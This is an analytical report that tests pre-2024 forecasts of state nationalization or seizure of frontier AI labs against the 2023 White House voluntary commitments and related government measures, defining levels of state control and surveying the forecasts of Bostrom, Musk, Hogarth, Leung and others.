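# Government actions in 2023 as a test of forecasts about state control of AI labs

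## What counts as a state taking control of an AI lab?

In 2023 the governments of the United States and Britain took their first large steps to oversee the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence. The US government collected safety promises from these companies and then used a defense law to make them report on their work. Britain set up a state body to test their models. Before 2024 several writers had forecast that states would go much further and nationalize or seize the leading AI companies once officials grasped what was at stake, while others expected governments to leave the lead to business. People have used "taking control" for anything from sending a company a questionnaire to expropriating it, so the events of 2023 are an early test of both forecasts only if the phrase has a fixed meaning.

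The labs in question are *frontier labs*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most forecasts of a state takeover concern labs that are close to building *AGI* (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) or *superintelligence* (AI that far exceeds them).

### Who built frontier models at the start of 2023

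Private companies built almost all of the significant AI models released in 2022. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), a yearly survey of the field, counted 32 significant machine-learning models from industry that year and three from universities. Universities had led until 2014, but the best models came to need more data, computing power and money than universities had. American institutions produced 54% of 2022's large language models, which work with text, and multimodal models, which also work with other material such as images. Private investors put $91.9 billion into AI worldwide that year, including $47.4 billion in the United States.

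Even fewer companies were training the most advanced models. These are usually compared by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and knew of no larger training run. Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2, both released later that year, used roughly a third and a fifth as much. Meta was further behind. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate because OpenAI refused to release basic technical information about the model, as Today in the Markets' *Tech executives meet senior US officials for 'frank discussion' of AI risks* (2023) reported, so everyone outside the company, including government officials, had to ask OpenAI or guess.

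Google and Meta paid for their own labs. OpenAI relied on Microsoft, which had invested in it in 2019 and 2021. In January 2023, OpenAI announced a further "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" from Microsoft (OpenAI, 2023). Anthropic, founded in 2021 and employing many former OpenAI staff, received $550 million from Google in 2023, according to the US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). It later received larger sums from Google and Amazon.

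Nuclear weapons and space flight started out as state programs. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes the lack of state involvement in AI as a departure from that history. As a result, a state that wants control over frontier AI has to get it from companies that already have owners, customers and lawyers.

ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, brought these companies to governments' attention. By the following spring it was the fastest-growing consumer application in history and a particular concern of US lawmakers, according to The Sociable's *Tech CEOs called to White House to discuss AI risks* (2023). On May 4, 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google met senior officials, including the commerce secretary and the national security adviser (The White House, 2023). President Biden, who had tried ChatGPT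 himself, told the executives to reduce the risks to individuals, society and national security, The Express Tribune reported. He also told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger" (Fortune, 2023).

### Four levels of control

State control comes in degrees. Four levels are enough to sort what governments did to the labs in 2023 and what forecasters thought they would do:

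- *Visibility*: the state learns what the lab is doing. It may receive test results or notice of a large training run, but it cannot stop anything.
- *Conditions*: the state sets rules for the lab and can forbid things, such as a release or a sale abroad.
- *Direction*: the state orders what the lab builds, or for whom.
- *Ownership*: the state holds the company itself or its key assets, such as its computers and its model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model).

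People most often blur the line between setting conditions on a lab and directing its work. An agency that blocks a dangerous model has a veto, but it can't make the lab build a different one.

*Regulation* means binding rules that leave ownership and day-to-day decisions with the company, so it covers only visibility and conditions. *Nationalization* means transferring a company or its key assets to state ownership, with or without payment. *Seizure* means taking direction or ownership of a lab without its consent. Nationalization and seizure overlap, but a government that buys a willing lab at a fair price has nationalized it without seizing it. A government that commandeers a lab's computers for a year under an emergency law has seized the lab, even though the shareholders keep all their shares.

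*Soft nationalization*, in which state control grows through many separate measures while the company stays in private hands, is harder to classify. No single measure can be an instance of it, and its early stages look exactly like regulation. Banks, airlines and drug makers face dense rules and regular inspections, and hardly anyone thinks the state has half-nationalized them. If the term is to mean more than "a lot of regulation", the measures presumably have to lead to the state directing the company, or at least move toward that. Whether the measures of 2023 were the start of such a progression is a separate dispute.

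The Cairo Review's 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* draws the steps a little differently, going from visibility through "conditional permission" and "operational integration" to hard nationalization. Its integration stage includes labs that have come to depend on defense and intelligence contracts. Such dependence can give a government great leverage, but a lab that is still free to turn the contract down is a supplier. This is why direction, as defined above, requires an order.

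Whether a lab consents needs to be tracked separately from how much control the state has. A lab may hand over its test results because a law requires it or because it promised to, and officials see the same documents either way. But if the lab later refuses, it faces penalties for breaking a law and only some embarrassment for breaking a promise.

### Why ownership and control come apart

Of the four levels, ownership does not necessarily include the powers of the levels below it. A shareholder's power over a company depends on votes, board seats and contract terms, and even a large investment may buy little of that power.

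Microsoft's position in early 2023 is a private example. In announcing the new billions, OpenAI added that it remained a capped-profit company (one that limits its investors' returns) under the governance of a non-profit. So the main backer of the leading lab did not get to run it. It did get other things. Microsoft's cloud service stayed the exclusive provider of OpenAI's computing. FTC staff, who examined this partnership along with Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, found that the investors had obtained consultation, control and exclusivity rights "to varying degrees", and that the labs had to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud. For a company that cannot train anything without rented computers, the landlord may matter more than the shareholder. (The agency learned all this by ordering the five companies to answer its questions, under a power it has used on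 other industries for decades. That is visibility, and it took no new AI law.)

States, too, can own part of a company without controlling it. By the middle of 2026 the US government owned shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum-computing firms, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported, but it did not run those industries. OpenAI then floated giving the public 5% of its own equity, with other labs to follow. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a public fund to hold 50% of the voting shares of US AI companies. *Wind of change*, a commentary on the two plans, contrasts a compulsory transfer like the senator's with a small donated stake that carries no board seats and no votes. A stake on those terms would give ownership but no control. Yet Washington held no such stake when it delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, which Tom's Hardware noted was only days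 before the 5% idea surfaced. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a government with equity in OpenAI would have a vested interest when it weighed whether to limit a release. If anything, that might make it a more lenient regulator.

People use "nationalize" to mean different things in this debate. When Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned in June 2026 that momentum was with those who want to nationalize the frontier labs (Fortune, 2026), the proposals under discussion were for public stakes of various sizes. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), uses the word in its full sense, to mean converting failed labs into public ones. Testing a forecast that uses the word requires knowing which meaning its author intended.

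### One lab under four regimes

Northlake, an imaginary private lab, has finished a model and plans to release it on June 1. The lab's tests show that the model is very good at finding security holes in software.

Under a *reporting duty*, Northlake has to send those test results to the government. This gives its safety staff and lawyers more work, but the chief executive still decides on June 1 whether to release the model. Officials alarmed by the results can call the company, go to the press or ask the legislature for new powers. Northlake may well give in to that pressure, but it can lawfully release the model if it doesn't.

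If releasing a model requires a *license*, Northlake can release it only with an agency's permission, but the agency can't force Northlake to release it. The agency may require Northlake to first train the model to refuse requests for help with attacks. Northlake may comply, appeal or drop the product, and it still chooses what to build next.

Now suppose officials conclude that the country's cyber defenders need a model that finds security holes. They issue a *compulsory order* requiring Northlake to supply the defenders first and to spend the summer adapting the model to their networks, for payment. The public release is delayed, either because the order forbids it or because the computers are in use. Northlake's shareholders still own the company and its managers still run daily operations, but the government decides who gets the model and when.

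In the United States, the government would probably take control through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey private industry for national defense. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Act appears to let the president make companies accept defense contracts and control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. A government could then monopolize the computing power needed for frontier training and in effect ban such training outside its own project, without literally nationalizing the labs. She adds that whether this is feasible is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Because the Act also covers surveys, which only collect information, its use does not by itself show how much control the government has taken.

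How much control a *state purchase* gives the government depends on what the state buys. If it buys a 5% stake without votes, Northlake's chief executive still makes the decision on June 1, and the state has only a financial interest. If it buys a majority of the votes, it can replace the board, and through the board the chief executive, so it has the final say even if it chooses not to use it. A "golden share", a special share with a veto over major decisions, can give a government roughly the power of a licensing agency. If the state buys the whole company, the release becomes a government decision, though a minister may leave it to the managers. Buying the whole company is nationalization, and it is also seizure if a law forced the owners to sell.

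Real cases are less clear-cut than Northlake's. After the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, The Cairo Review wrote that it was still unclear who had the authority to delay or restrict a frontier model.

### How to test a forecast that begins with "if"

Many takeover forecasts name no year. They predict that governments will act once a *trigger condition* is met, such as officials believing that superintelligence is near. The absence of a takeover is evidence against such a forecast only if its trigger condition has been met.

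The forecast "If officials believe X, they will do Y" is wrong only if officials believed X and did not do Y. If they never believed X, their inaction doesn't count against the forecast. The forecast also isn't wrong if they did Y for some other reason, unless the forecaster wrote "only if".

Forecasters rarely mean that a takeover will always follow the trigger condition, so a failed prediction makes a forecast less likely to be right without refuting it. Suppose one forecaster gives a takeover a 90% chance if the condition holds, and a rival gives it 30%. If the condition holds and no takeover follows, a neutral reader should shift the odds by a factor of seven toward the rival, who gave that outcome a 70% chance while the first forecaster gave it 10%. If the condition never holds, neither forecast has been tested and the odds stay the same.

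It is hard to find out whether X held. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* argues that the government clearly doesn't know this, because officials who understood the situation would be rushing to nationalize or ban the technology. The commenter may be right about the officials, but scoring forecasts this way makes them impossible to refute, since every case of inaction is taken as proof that officials didn't believe AGI was coming. Evidence of what officials believed has to come from sources other than the action that the belief is supposed to explain, such as briefings, memos, testimony, budgets, and hiring.

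The evidence also has to show that leaders expect superintelligence soon. In May 2023 the White House press secretary described Biden as "extensively briefed on ChatGPT", according to PBS. Together with Biden's remark about enormous danger, this is decent evidence that he was paying attention and was worried, but very weak evidence that he expected superintelligence soon.

Inaction should count against a forecast only after the state has had time to carry out the predicted action, which can take days for an emergency order and years for a statute.

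That leaves four possible verdicts:

- *Confirmed*: the trigger condition held and the predicted action followed, at the level of control the forecast named. Where a forecast has no trigger condition, the action only has to have happened in time.
- *Overturned*: the condition held, or the forecast had none, and events went the other way.
- *Untested*: the condition did not hold, or the forecast's deadline has yet to pass.
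- *Too vague to score*: nobody can tell what would have counted as failure. "Governments will get involved" fits a reporting duty and an expropriation equally well.

Forecasts that governments will stay passive can also be ambiguous. For example, a reporting requirement would disprove "states will leave AI to the companies" if it means that governments will not interfere at all, but not if it means that they will not tell labs what to build. If neither the wording nor the context shows which meaning was intended, the forecast is too vague to score.

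## What did people forecast before 2024?

Most pre-2024 forecasts about states and AI labs are short, and several take up only a sentence or a paragraph in a work about something else. None of the forecasters gave a probability, and only one gave even a rough number of years. Their exact wording therefore matters a great deal: who would act, what they would do, and what had to happen first.

### Nationalization once superintelligence looks near

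The most detailed forecast of a government takeover is in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In its fifth chapter, Bostrom considers whether the first project to build a superintelligent machine could get far enough ahead to dominate the world. According to a chapter summary on the Productivity Readers blog, *Superintelligence* (2020), he thought security interests would give governments a reason to nationalize any project that might build such a machine. If international institutions were strong enough by then, they might take charge of the project instead. In either case, officials would first have to identify the leading project.

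Carrigan's *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* quotes a passage by Bostrom on how governments might respond if superintelligence seemed near. Bostrom observed that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, and presumed this was because hardly anyone thought superintelligence was imminent. He wrote that if prestigious scientists came to believe there was a substantial chance that superintelligence was "just around the corner", the major intelligence agencies would "probably" start to monitor the people and groups doing relevant work. Any project that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized". He added that if political elites became convinced of the danger, civilian work in sensitive areas "might be regulated or outlawed".

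Bostrom used "probably" only for the monitoring. He wrote that governments *could* nationalize a project they had been watching, which describes what they would be able to do. The chapter's general argument also implies that they would have a motive, so it is fair to read him as expecting nationalization. But because he wrote "could", the passage can be defended after almost any outcome.

The passage also contains two trigger conditions. Monitoring, and with it the opportunity to nationalize, depends on when scientists think superintelligence will arrive, while regulation or a ban depends on how risky politicians think AI is. An official could easily hold one belief without the other. Someone who thinks superintelligence is near and harmless has a strong reason to want control of the leading project but no reason to outlaw it. Someone who worries about AI in general, with no view on when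 superintelligence will arrive, has a reason to regulate but little reason to nationalize.

Bostrom thought it would be fairly easy to track only the leading project, since watching the several best-funded ones might be enough. Preventing all unauthorized work would take much wider surveillance, because small groups and individuals could also make some progress. He expected AI research to be harder to monitor than attempts to emulate a brain in software, which need a lot of equipment, because AI research "requires only a personal computer". By 2023 this was no longer true of frontier research, which needed computing power that only a few big companies could supply. An agency looking for the leading project would have had a short list of labs to check, so difficulty finding them would not explain a failure by governments to act.

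Carrigan called Bostrom's expectation politically naive, in particular because it assumes that technology firms are not already closely tied to the national security apparatus. This objection disputes the predicted action but not the condition that would trigger it. A government with close ties to a lab may get what it wants by asking or paying, without needing to own the lab.

In February 2018 Bostrom told the World Government Summit in Dubai that governments could do little at that point to control superintelligence, according to TradeArabia's *Future of superintelligence far from clear* (2018). This is consistent with his book's forecast that governments would step in later, because he was talking about what they could usefully do in 2018, years before he expected scientists to agree that superintelligence was close.

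*Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) opened an online reading group's discussion of the same chapter, in which participants raised economic dominance as a different trigger. One participant suggested that an AI project could come to dominate the world by stealing wealth faster than the world economy grew. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war. He said that a project starting with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a thousandfold rise in productivity. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have many of its assets "confiscated by force" than to get away with stealing everyone else's. He also said he would be quite surprised if the world were still completely unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

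Christiano was comparing two outcomes, so his remark does not imply that confiscation is likely. He did not say who would confiscate, though states are the obvious candidates. His condition would be met much later than Bostrom's, because it requires a firm to have become dominant, while Bostrom's requires only that scientists expect superintelligence soon.

A looser version of the takeover forecast circulated in online discussions of AI risk in the early 2020s. It held that states would recognize the importance of AI some years before superintelligence and then either nationalize the promising projects or oversee them. Skeptics wondered whether a big company could stay independent by playing countries off against each other, or by making its products look too harmless to be worth seizing. Proponents replied that a state can take property on its own territory, so a company would have to move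 its hardware abroad before officials noticed, and even that might not be enough. The argument about state power is sound, but the forecast is hard to test because "oversee" can mean anything from requiring a yearly report to placing an official with a veto in the lab. At least one person who made this forecast no longer endorses the essay it came from.

### "At gunpoint, if necessary"

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the bluntest forecast of a government takeover in a series of tweets on September 4, 2017, reproduced in The Irish News (2017). He linked to an article about Vladimir Putin's remark that the nation leading in AI "will be the ruler of the world", then wrote that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. He added that governments do not have to follow ordinary law and would take companies' AI "at gunpoint, if necessary".

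He was answering Andrew Kemendo, the founder of a small technology company, who had forecast the opposite. Kemendo had argued that governments "suck at AI" and that "it will be a corporation that builds a military that wins this", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. Both men could agree that companies were better at AI, but they disagreed about whether this would give the companies power over the state or give the state a reason to seize their AI.

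In the tweet, Musk doesn't say when governments would act, which governments would do so, or how capable AI would have to be first. His only explicit condition is "if necessary", which presumably means that governments would use force only if companies would not otherwise hand over the technology. If every lab willingly sold its models to the military, Musk would be right that governments obtain the technology, but nobody would learn whether they would have used guns. It is also unclear what "obtain AI" covers, since government agents could copy a model's weights without taking over the company or changing its staff or shareholders.

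Musk wanted governments to regulate AI, but he expected something closer to seizure at gunpoint. In July 2017 he had told a meeting of US governors that AI was the greatest risk facing civilization, according to Morris (2017) in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*. *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause* (Gajanan, 2017) reports that he had also called for government oversight of AI development. People on both sides of this debate often confused what they wanted governments to do with what they thought governments would do, and only the second can count as a forecast.

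### A Manhattan Project for AGI

A state can also take the lead in AI by outspending the labs. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked when governments would be tempted to try. They argued that this depends on the problem's "surface area", or how easily researchers can split it into parts and work on them at the same time. In 1932 the US government could have spent 40% of national income on nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. By 1942 scientists had broken the problem into pieces such as uranium enrichment and metallurgy, and more money could speed up the work enormously.

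Levin and Maas argued that AGI research might reach the same stage, which they called the "runway". Once officials saw a clear list of engineering problems between them and AGI, they could spend money to get there much sooner. They would also reason that their rivals could do the same, and that they had better start first. States could therefore lose their willingness to cooperate internationally quite suddenly, even if they had no wish to dominate anyone.

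At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4% of US GDP, equivalent to around $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. Levin and Maas thought that only several of the richest states, and no private companies, could afford to spend this much. That assumption looks weak in hindsight, because private investors put more than $80 billion into AI in 2022 alone, although they spread it across the whole industry.

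This forecast could come true without the state taking over any lab, because the project could be spread over many places and could work through secret support for private companies. By the definitions used here, a company that accepts such money is a supplier until the state starts giving it orders. Labs outside the project might still suffer. Levin and Maas warned that new rules on immigration, intellectual property and exports could disrupt private research.

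They thought AGI might arrive through a single sudden discovery, in which case there would never be a runway, but they considered it most likely that there would be one and that nobody had reached it by 2020. As evidence, they noted that no lab had even multibillion-dollar annual funding, though five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion. They also expected false alarms like the one between 1983 and 1993, when the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on what would now be called AGI, far too early.

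They suggested judging whether the runway was near by watching how labs and governments behaved. A lab that suddenly attracted far more money might know something, and so might a government that abruptly turned nationalistic about AI research or put unexplained funds into partnerships with companies. Microsoft's multibillion-dollar deal with OpenAI in January 2023 is roughly the kind of signal they had in mind for labs. The government signal is less useful for testing the forecast, because it is itself a government action and not separate evidence of what officials believed.

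### Intervention by degrees

Other forecasters expected states to increase their control over AI companies gradually. Ian Hogarth, then a British technology investor and later chair of the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, predicted in his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism* that rapid progress in machine learning would force governments to act. He thought governments had reason to worry because AI would create huge businesses while destroying millions of jobs, change warfare, and eventually speed up science, so that the leading country might pull ahead in everything else.

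Hogarth listed nine things a state could do to advance its interests in AI, roughly from the most to the least common over the previous decade:

1. Fund research.
2. Help set standards and regulations that suit domestic concerns and companies.
3. Subsidize venture capital.
4. Invest directly in key companies.
5. Become an important customer of domestic companies.
6. Block foreign takeovers of domestic AI companies.
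7. Block foreign investment in them.
8. Block their partnerships with foreign companies.
9. Nationalize them.

Hogarth expected governments to make much more use of the measures near the bottom within a few years, but the list doesn't show where its bottom begins. If the bottom includes the three kinds of blocking, a government could fulfill the forecast without nationalizing a lab or otherwise changing who owns it. His next sentence supports this reading, since he wrote there that political leaders in particular would start to ask whether to block acquisitions of important AI startups, or even reverse them. Some of this was already happening. In January 2018 France had announced that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval, and in March President Trump had blocked the takeover of the US chipmaker Qualcomm.

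The list jumps from conditions to ownership and leaves out direction: Hogarth had no item for ordering a private company to build something.

Hogarth's main example of an acquisition worth reversing was DeepMind, the London lab that Google had bought for £400 million in 2014. He asked whether Britain should buy it back and make it independent, and guessed that the price could be anywhere from $5 billion to $50 billion. This would require public money and perhaps public ownership, but the aim was to free the lab from Google, not to have ministers run it. He did not predict that it would happen, and his conversations with British politicians gave him little reason to. Brexit was distracting everyone. Conservative members of parliament always brought up British Leyland, a carmaker whose state rescue had become a standard example of failed intervention. The Labour leadership wanted to nationalize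 railways, water and energy, and was not thinking about AI.

Hogarth again used the Manhattan Project to explain why he expected a change. The US government at first ignored the physicists who warned about nuclear weapons, but the project grew from no staff in 1941 to more than 100,000 within three years. He thought states were slow to act but very hard to stop once they started, and that public spending on AI at the time was tiny compared with what would come once governments understood the stakes.

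He also forecast that US antitrust action against Google and Amazon would not materialize, because "for now" Washington would care more about its position against China. He expected the same rivalry to make governments interfere with AI companies abroad.

In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) based her forecasts on a more systematic study of history. She studied aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States, three technologies with both wide economic uses and large effects on national security. From these she built a model of how relations between the state, firms and researchers change as a technology matures. Researchers make the first discoveries, often with state money. Firms then commercialize the technology and take over most of the research, and the state becomes a customer with limited influence. That arrangement lasts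 until something disturbs it, typically competition with another country or public alarm. The state then passes laws to regain some influence.

In 2019 Leung placed AI in the middle, commercial phase, with the disturbance already on its way in the form of China's rise. She made three main predictions:

- The US government would use tools such as export controls to keep AI technology, knowledge and talent from its adversaries. The Commerce Department had already announced in November 2018 that it meant to revise export rules for emerging technologies, with AI as the longest section. She expected such controls to work poorly on software, as they had with encryption, and to meet resistance from companies and scientists.
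- AI companies would split into those willing to work with the military and those that refused. In 2018, after more than 4,000 employees had protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. But the defense startup Anduril soon began work on Maven, and companies with less public exposure were happy to sell.
- AI researchers would lose influence. Google's staff had won, but Amazon and Microsoft had kept their government contracts despite similar protests. She also expected the state to restrict the movement of researchers and the exchange of research, perhaps through visa rules or reviews before publication.

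Overall, she expected the law to constrain AI companies more and the government to press them harder to serve defense. She did not predict that the state would order labs to build things, let alone own the labs. One of her historical findings suggests limits to the state's influence over them. The state had kept more control over industries that depended on it as a customer, whereas frontier labs in 2023 depended mainly on private money.

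Leung described her predictions as conservative by design, because a model built from past patterns does not account for exceptional events. For example, AI companies might become richer and more powerful than any companies before them. Conversely, tension with China might let the state marshal the industry far more effectively than she predicted.

Much of the disagreement between these forecasters comes from which technology they compared AI with. Hogarth, and Levin and Maas, compared it with nuclear weapons, whose development the state ran. Leung compared it with technologies that firms commercialized, where the state mostly made rules and bought products. Her account could be right for ordinary AI and Bostrom's for AI close to superintelligence. AI in 2023 was a commercial product with private customers, which favors her comparison, but Bostrom's forecast is about a later stage, when leading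 scientists would think that something far more powerful was about to arrive.

### Expecting companies to keep the lead

Clear forecasts that governments would stay passive are harder to find. Kemendo's tweet is a clear but extreme example, because he expected a corporation to win even the military contest. More often, people described companies as beyond the reach of the state. Leung wrote her predictions partly to counter commentary that treated AI companies as "too big to regulate", and she cited press articles from 2017 and 2018 as examples. The headline of one article only raised the question of whether Amazon and Alphabet had become that big.

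In a 2018 talk, Leung argued that companies were better placed than governments to lead on governing AI. This was mainly a view about who *should* lead, so it doesn't conflict with her forecast a year later that the state would assert itself.

Others doubted that governments would notice in time. In July 2017, Musk called for regulation before the technology went too far, which suggests he feared that governments would act late, though this is weaker than a forecast. Levin and Maas thought that officials in 2020 found it hard to see AGI as an imminent threat or a decisive opportunity, and hoped that better measures of progress could serve as a "fire alarm", a term they took from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that no such alarm would sound and that, shortly before AGI arrived, experts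 would still be disagreeing about how near it was. If he was right, Bostrom's trigger condition might never be met, or might be met too late for governments to nationalize anything.

The published forecasts probably overstate how many informed people expected a takeover before 2024, because people who expect governments to do something dramatic are more likely to write about it than people who expect them to do little.

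### What forecasting sites can add

Online forecasting sites could in principle correct for this, because they collect forecasts from people who aren't promoting an essay. In late 2024, the 69 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* gave a median probability of 12% that the group would be part of a nationalized organization. The question includes the trigger condition, since it concerns whichever group actually develops AGI. But it might not count as nationalization if a government directed that group by emergency order without owning it.

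Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*, a prediction market with a deadline of 2030, stood at 21%. Its definition of "take control" is much better than any in the essays. It requires direct managerial authority over the company or its major technologies, and that control must be dominant but need not be complete. This is at least "direction" on the four-level scale. The price rose by 15 percentage points when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his essays *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. As far as the market shows, the essays moved opinion a great deal without any government action.

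A question's wording can matter even more. The forecast for "soft nationalization" of at least one frontier company was 75% in Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024). The forecast was 20% on a related question about whether the US government would take control of any US AI company or project before 2029. Only three people forecast on the first question, which is too few to learn much from, but the gap fits the suspicion that "soft nationalization" covers a lot of ordinary regulation.

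None of these figures shows what people expected before 2023, because the forecasters had already seen what governments did that year. Predictions made during 2023 have the same problem. Someone who forecast closer government involvement in November 2023 can't be credited with predicting the promises that the White House had collected in July. All the forecasts in the table below predate the 2023 measures.

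### The forecasts side by side

A trigger condition marked "implied" comes from the context of the forecast and not from its wording.

| Forecast | Who acts | What they do | Trigger condition | By when | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014, on nationalization | Intelligence agencies, then governments | Monitor AI projects, then nationalize any that makes enough progress | Prestigious scientists commonly see a substantial chance that superintelligence is very near | No date | "Probably" for monitoring, "could" for nationalization |
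| Bostrom, 2014, on regulation | Governments (implied) | Regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas | Political elites believe that the risk is serious | No date | "Might" |
| Christiano, 2014 | States (implied) | Confiscate a firm's assets by force | The firm becomes economically dominant through AI | No date | Much likelier than the firm stealing the world's resources |
| Musk, 2017 | Governments | Obtain companies' AI, by force if necessary | National rivalry over AI (implied); for force, companies that won't hand it over (implied) | No date | "Will" |
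| Kemendo, 2017 | A corporation | Builds the military that wins | None | No date | "Will" |
| Hogarth, 2018, on intervention | National governments | Do more of the rarer measures: blocking foreign takeovers, investment and partnerships, and nationalizing | Continued rapid progress in machine learning | "Next few years" | A "personal belief" |
| Hogarth, 2018, on antitrust | US government | Takes no antitrust action against Google or Amazon | Washington cares more about competing with China | "For now" | "Will not" |
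| Leung, 2019 | US government | Tightens the law, uses export controls and presses companies to serve defense | Competition with China and growing public concern | No date | "Likely", "should expect" |
| Levin and Maas, 2020 | One or more of the richest states | Fund a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, possibly through private companies | Officials see a clear engineering route to AGI | No date | "Plausible" |
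| Online discussion, early 2020s | States | Nationalize or oversee promising projects | States recognize the importance of AI | Before superintelligence | Expected, without a number |

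## What did the White House get from the labs by agreement?

In 2023, the White House began by asking AI companies for promises, which it got within three months. None of the earlier forecasts mentioned this step. In 2026, under a different president, the White House used the same method twice more, in an executive order on testing models before release and in an accord that six companies signed.

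### From the May meeting to the signatures

The White House made its main demand when it invited the chief executives to the May 4, 2023 meeting. It told them that President Biden expected them to "make sure their products are safe" before release, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, Microsoft CEOs called to AI meeting at White House* (2023). Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials then met with them for more than an hour, McCabe reported in *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI*.

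Both sides sounded cooperative. Biden said he hoped the executives could "educate us" about what would protect society, and Harris said companies had to obey existing laws and make their products safe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that "we're surprisingly on the same page", according to The Ghana Report's *White House tells tech CEOs they have ‘moral duty’ on AI*. Polite public remarks are weak evidence of intentions, but officials who ask an industry what rules it needs are probably not planning to take it over.

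The White House did not invite Meta to the meeting, which an official said was for companies "currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products (Fortune, 2023). Meta was still one of the seven companies whose commitments the White House announced on July 21, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024.

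The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and it named GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among those existing models. The companies therefore made no promises about products they were already selling, and a lab could avoid the commitments by building a model no better than GPT-4. Most of the companies that signed in September were far behind the frontier, so the same wording would have committed them to almost nothing. Presumably for that reason, the White House changed it to cover any model more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

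### What the companies promised

The document ran to three pages and contained eight commitments, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out in detail:

1. Test models for dangers such as help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and autonomous control of other systems, using both staff and outside experts. The industry calls this *red-teaming*: attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses first.
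2. Share information about risks, dangerous new capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with governments and other companies.
3. Protect proprietary and unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal employees.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other means of showing that AI made a sound recording or an image.
6. Publish reports on what each model can do, where it fails, and which uses are appropriate.
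7. Research risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens adapt to the technology.

Lawyers who read the document in 2023 gave different impressions of how much of this was new. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) described "significant new security testing", while WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) pointed out that many AI companies already did red-teaming. They can both be right, because companies normally did some testing but didn't normally test for the full list of dangers. By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues could find public evidence of this fuller testing at only two of the 16 companies.

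Some of the other promises cost the companies very little. Any company that sells a model wants to describe what it can do, and all 16 did. Labs also have an obvious commercial reason to guard weights that cost a fortune to produce. (The third commitment did not stop Meta from giving away the weights of its Llama models, because it covered only weights that a company meant to keep private.)

The second commitment was the novel one, and the only one under which the government would learn things that the public did not. In it, the labs agreed, at least in principle, to tell officials about dangerous capabilities. No company agreed in any of the eight commitments to wait for official permission, change its research plans or build anything for the state.

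### What stood behind a promise without a statute

No law required any of this, and the document set no penalty for failing to do it. A company that signed still had three reasons to keep its word.

Concern for their reputations gave the companies one reason to keep their promises. The companies had made the promises in public, beside a president, and reporters and researchers could check on them later. But fear of embarrassment only motivates a company if outsiders can tell when it has broken its promise, and the White House set up no way to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done.

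Consumer-protection law was a second reason. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long treated a broken public promise about privacy or security as a possible deception. If a lab advertises that outside experts test its models before release and then skips the tests, the FTC can bring a case without an AI statute. It would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. That is feasible for a claim about a specific test but nearly impossible for a promise to work on "protecting children", because hardly any conduct could prove it false. A first case usually ends in an order to stop, with fines only if the company later violates the order. Facebook paid its $5 billion privacy penalty in 2019 for violating a 2012 order.

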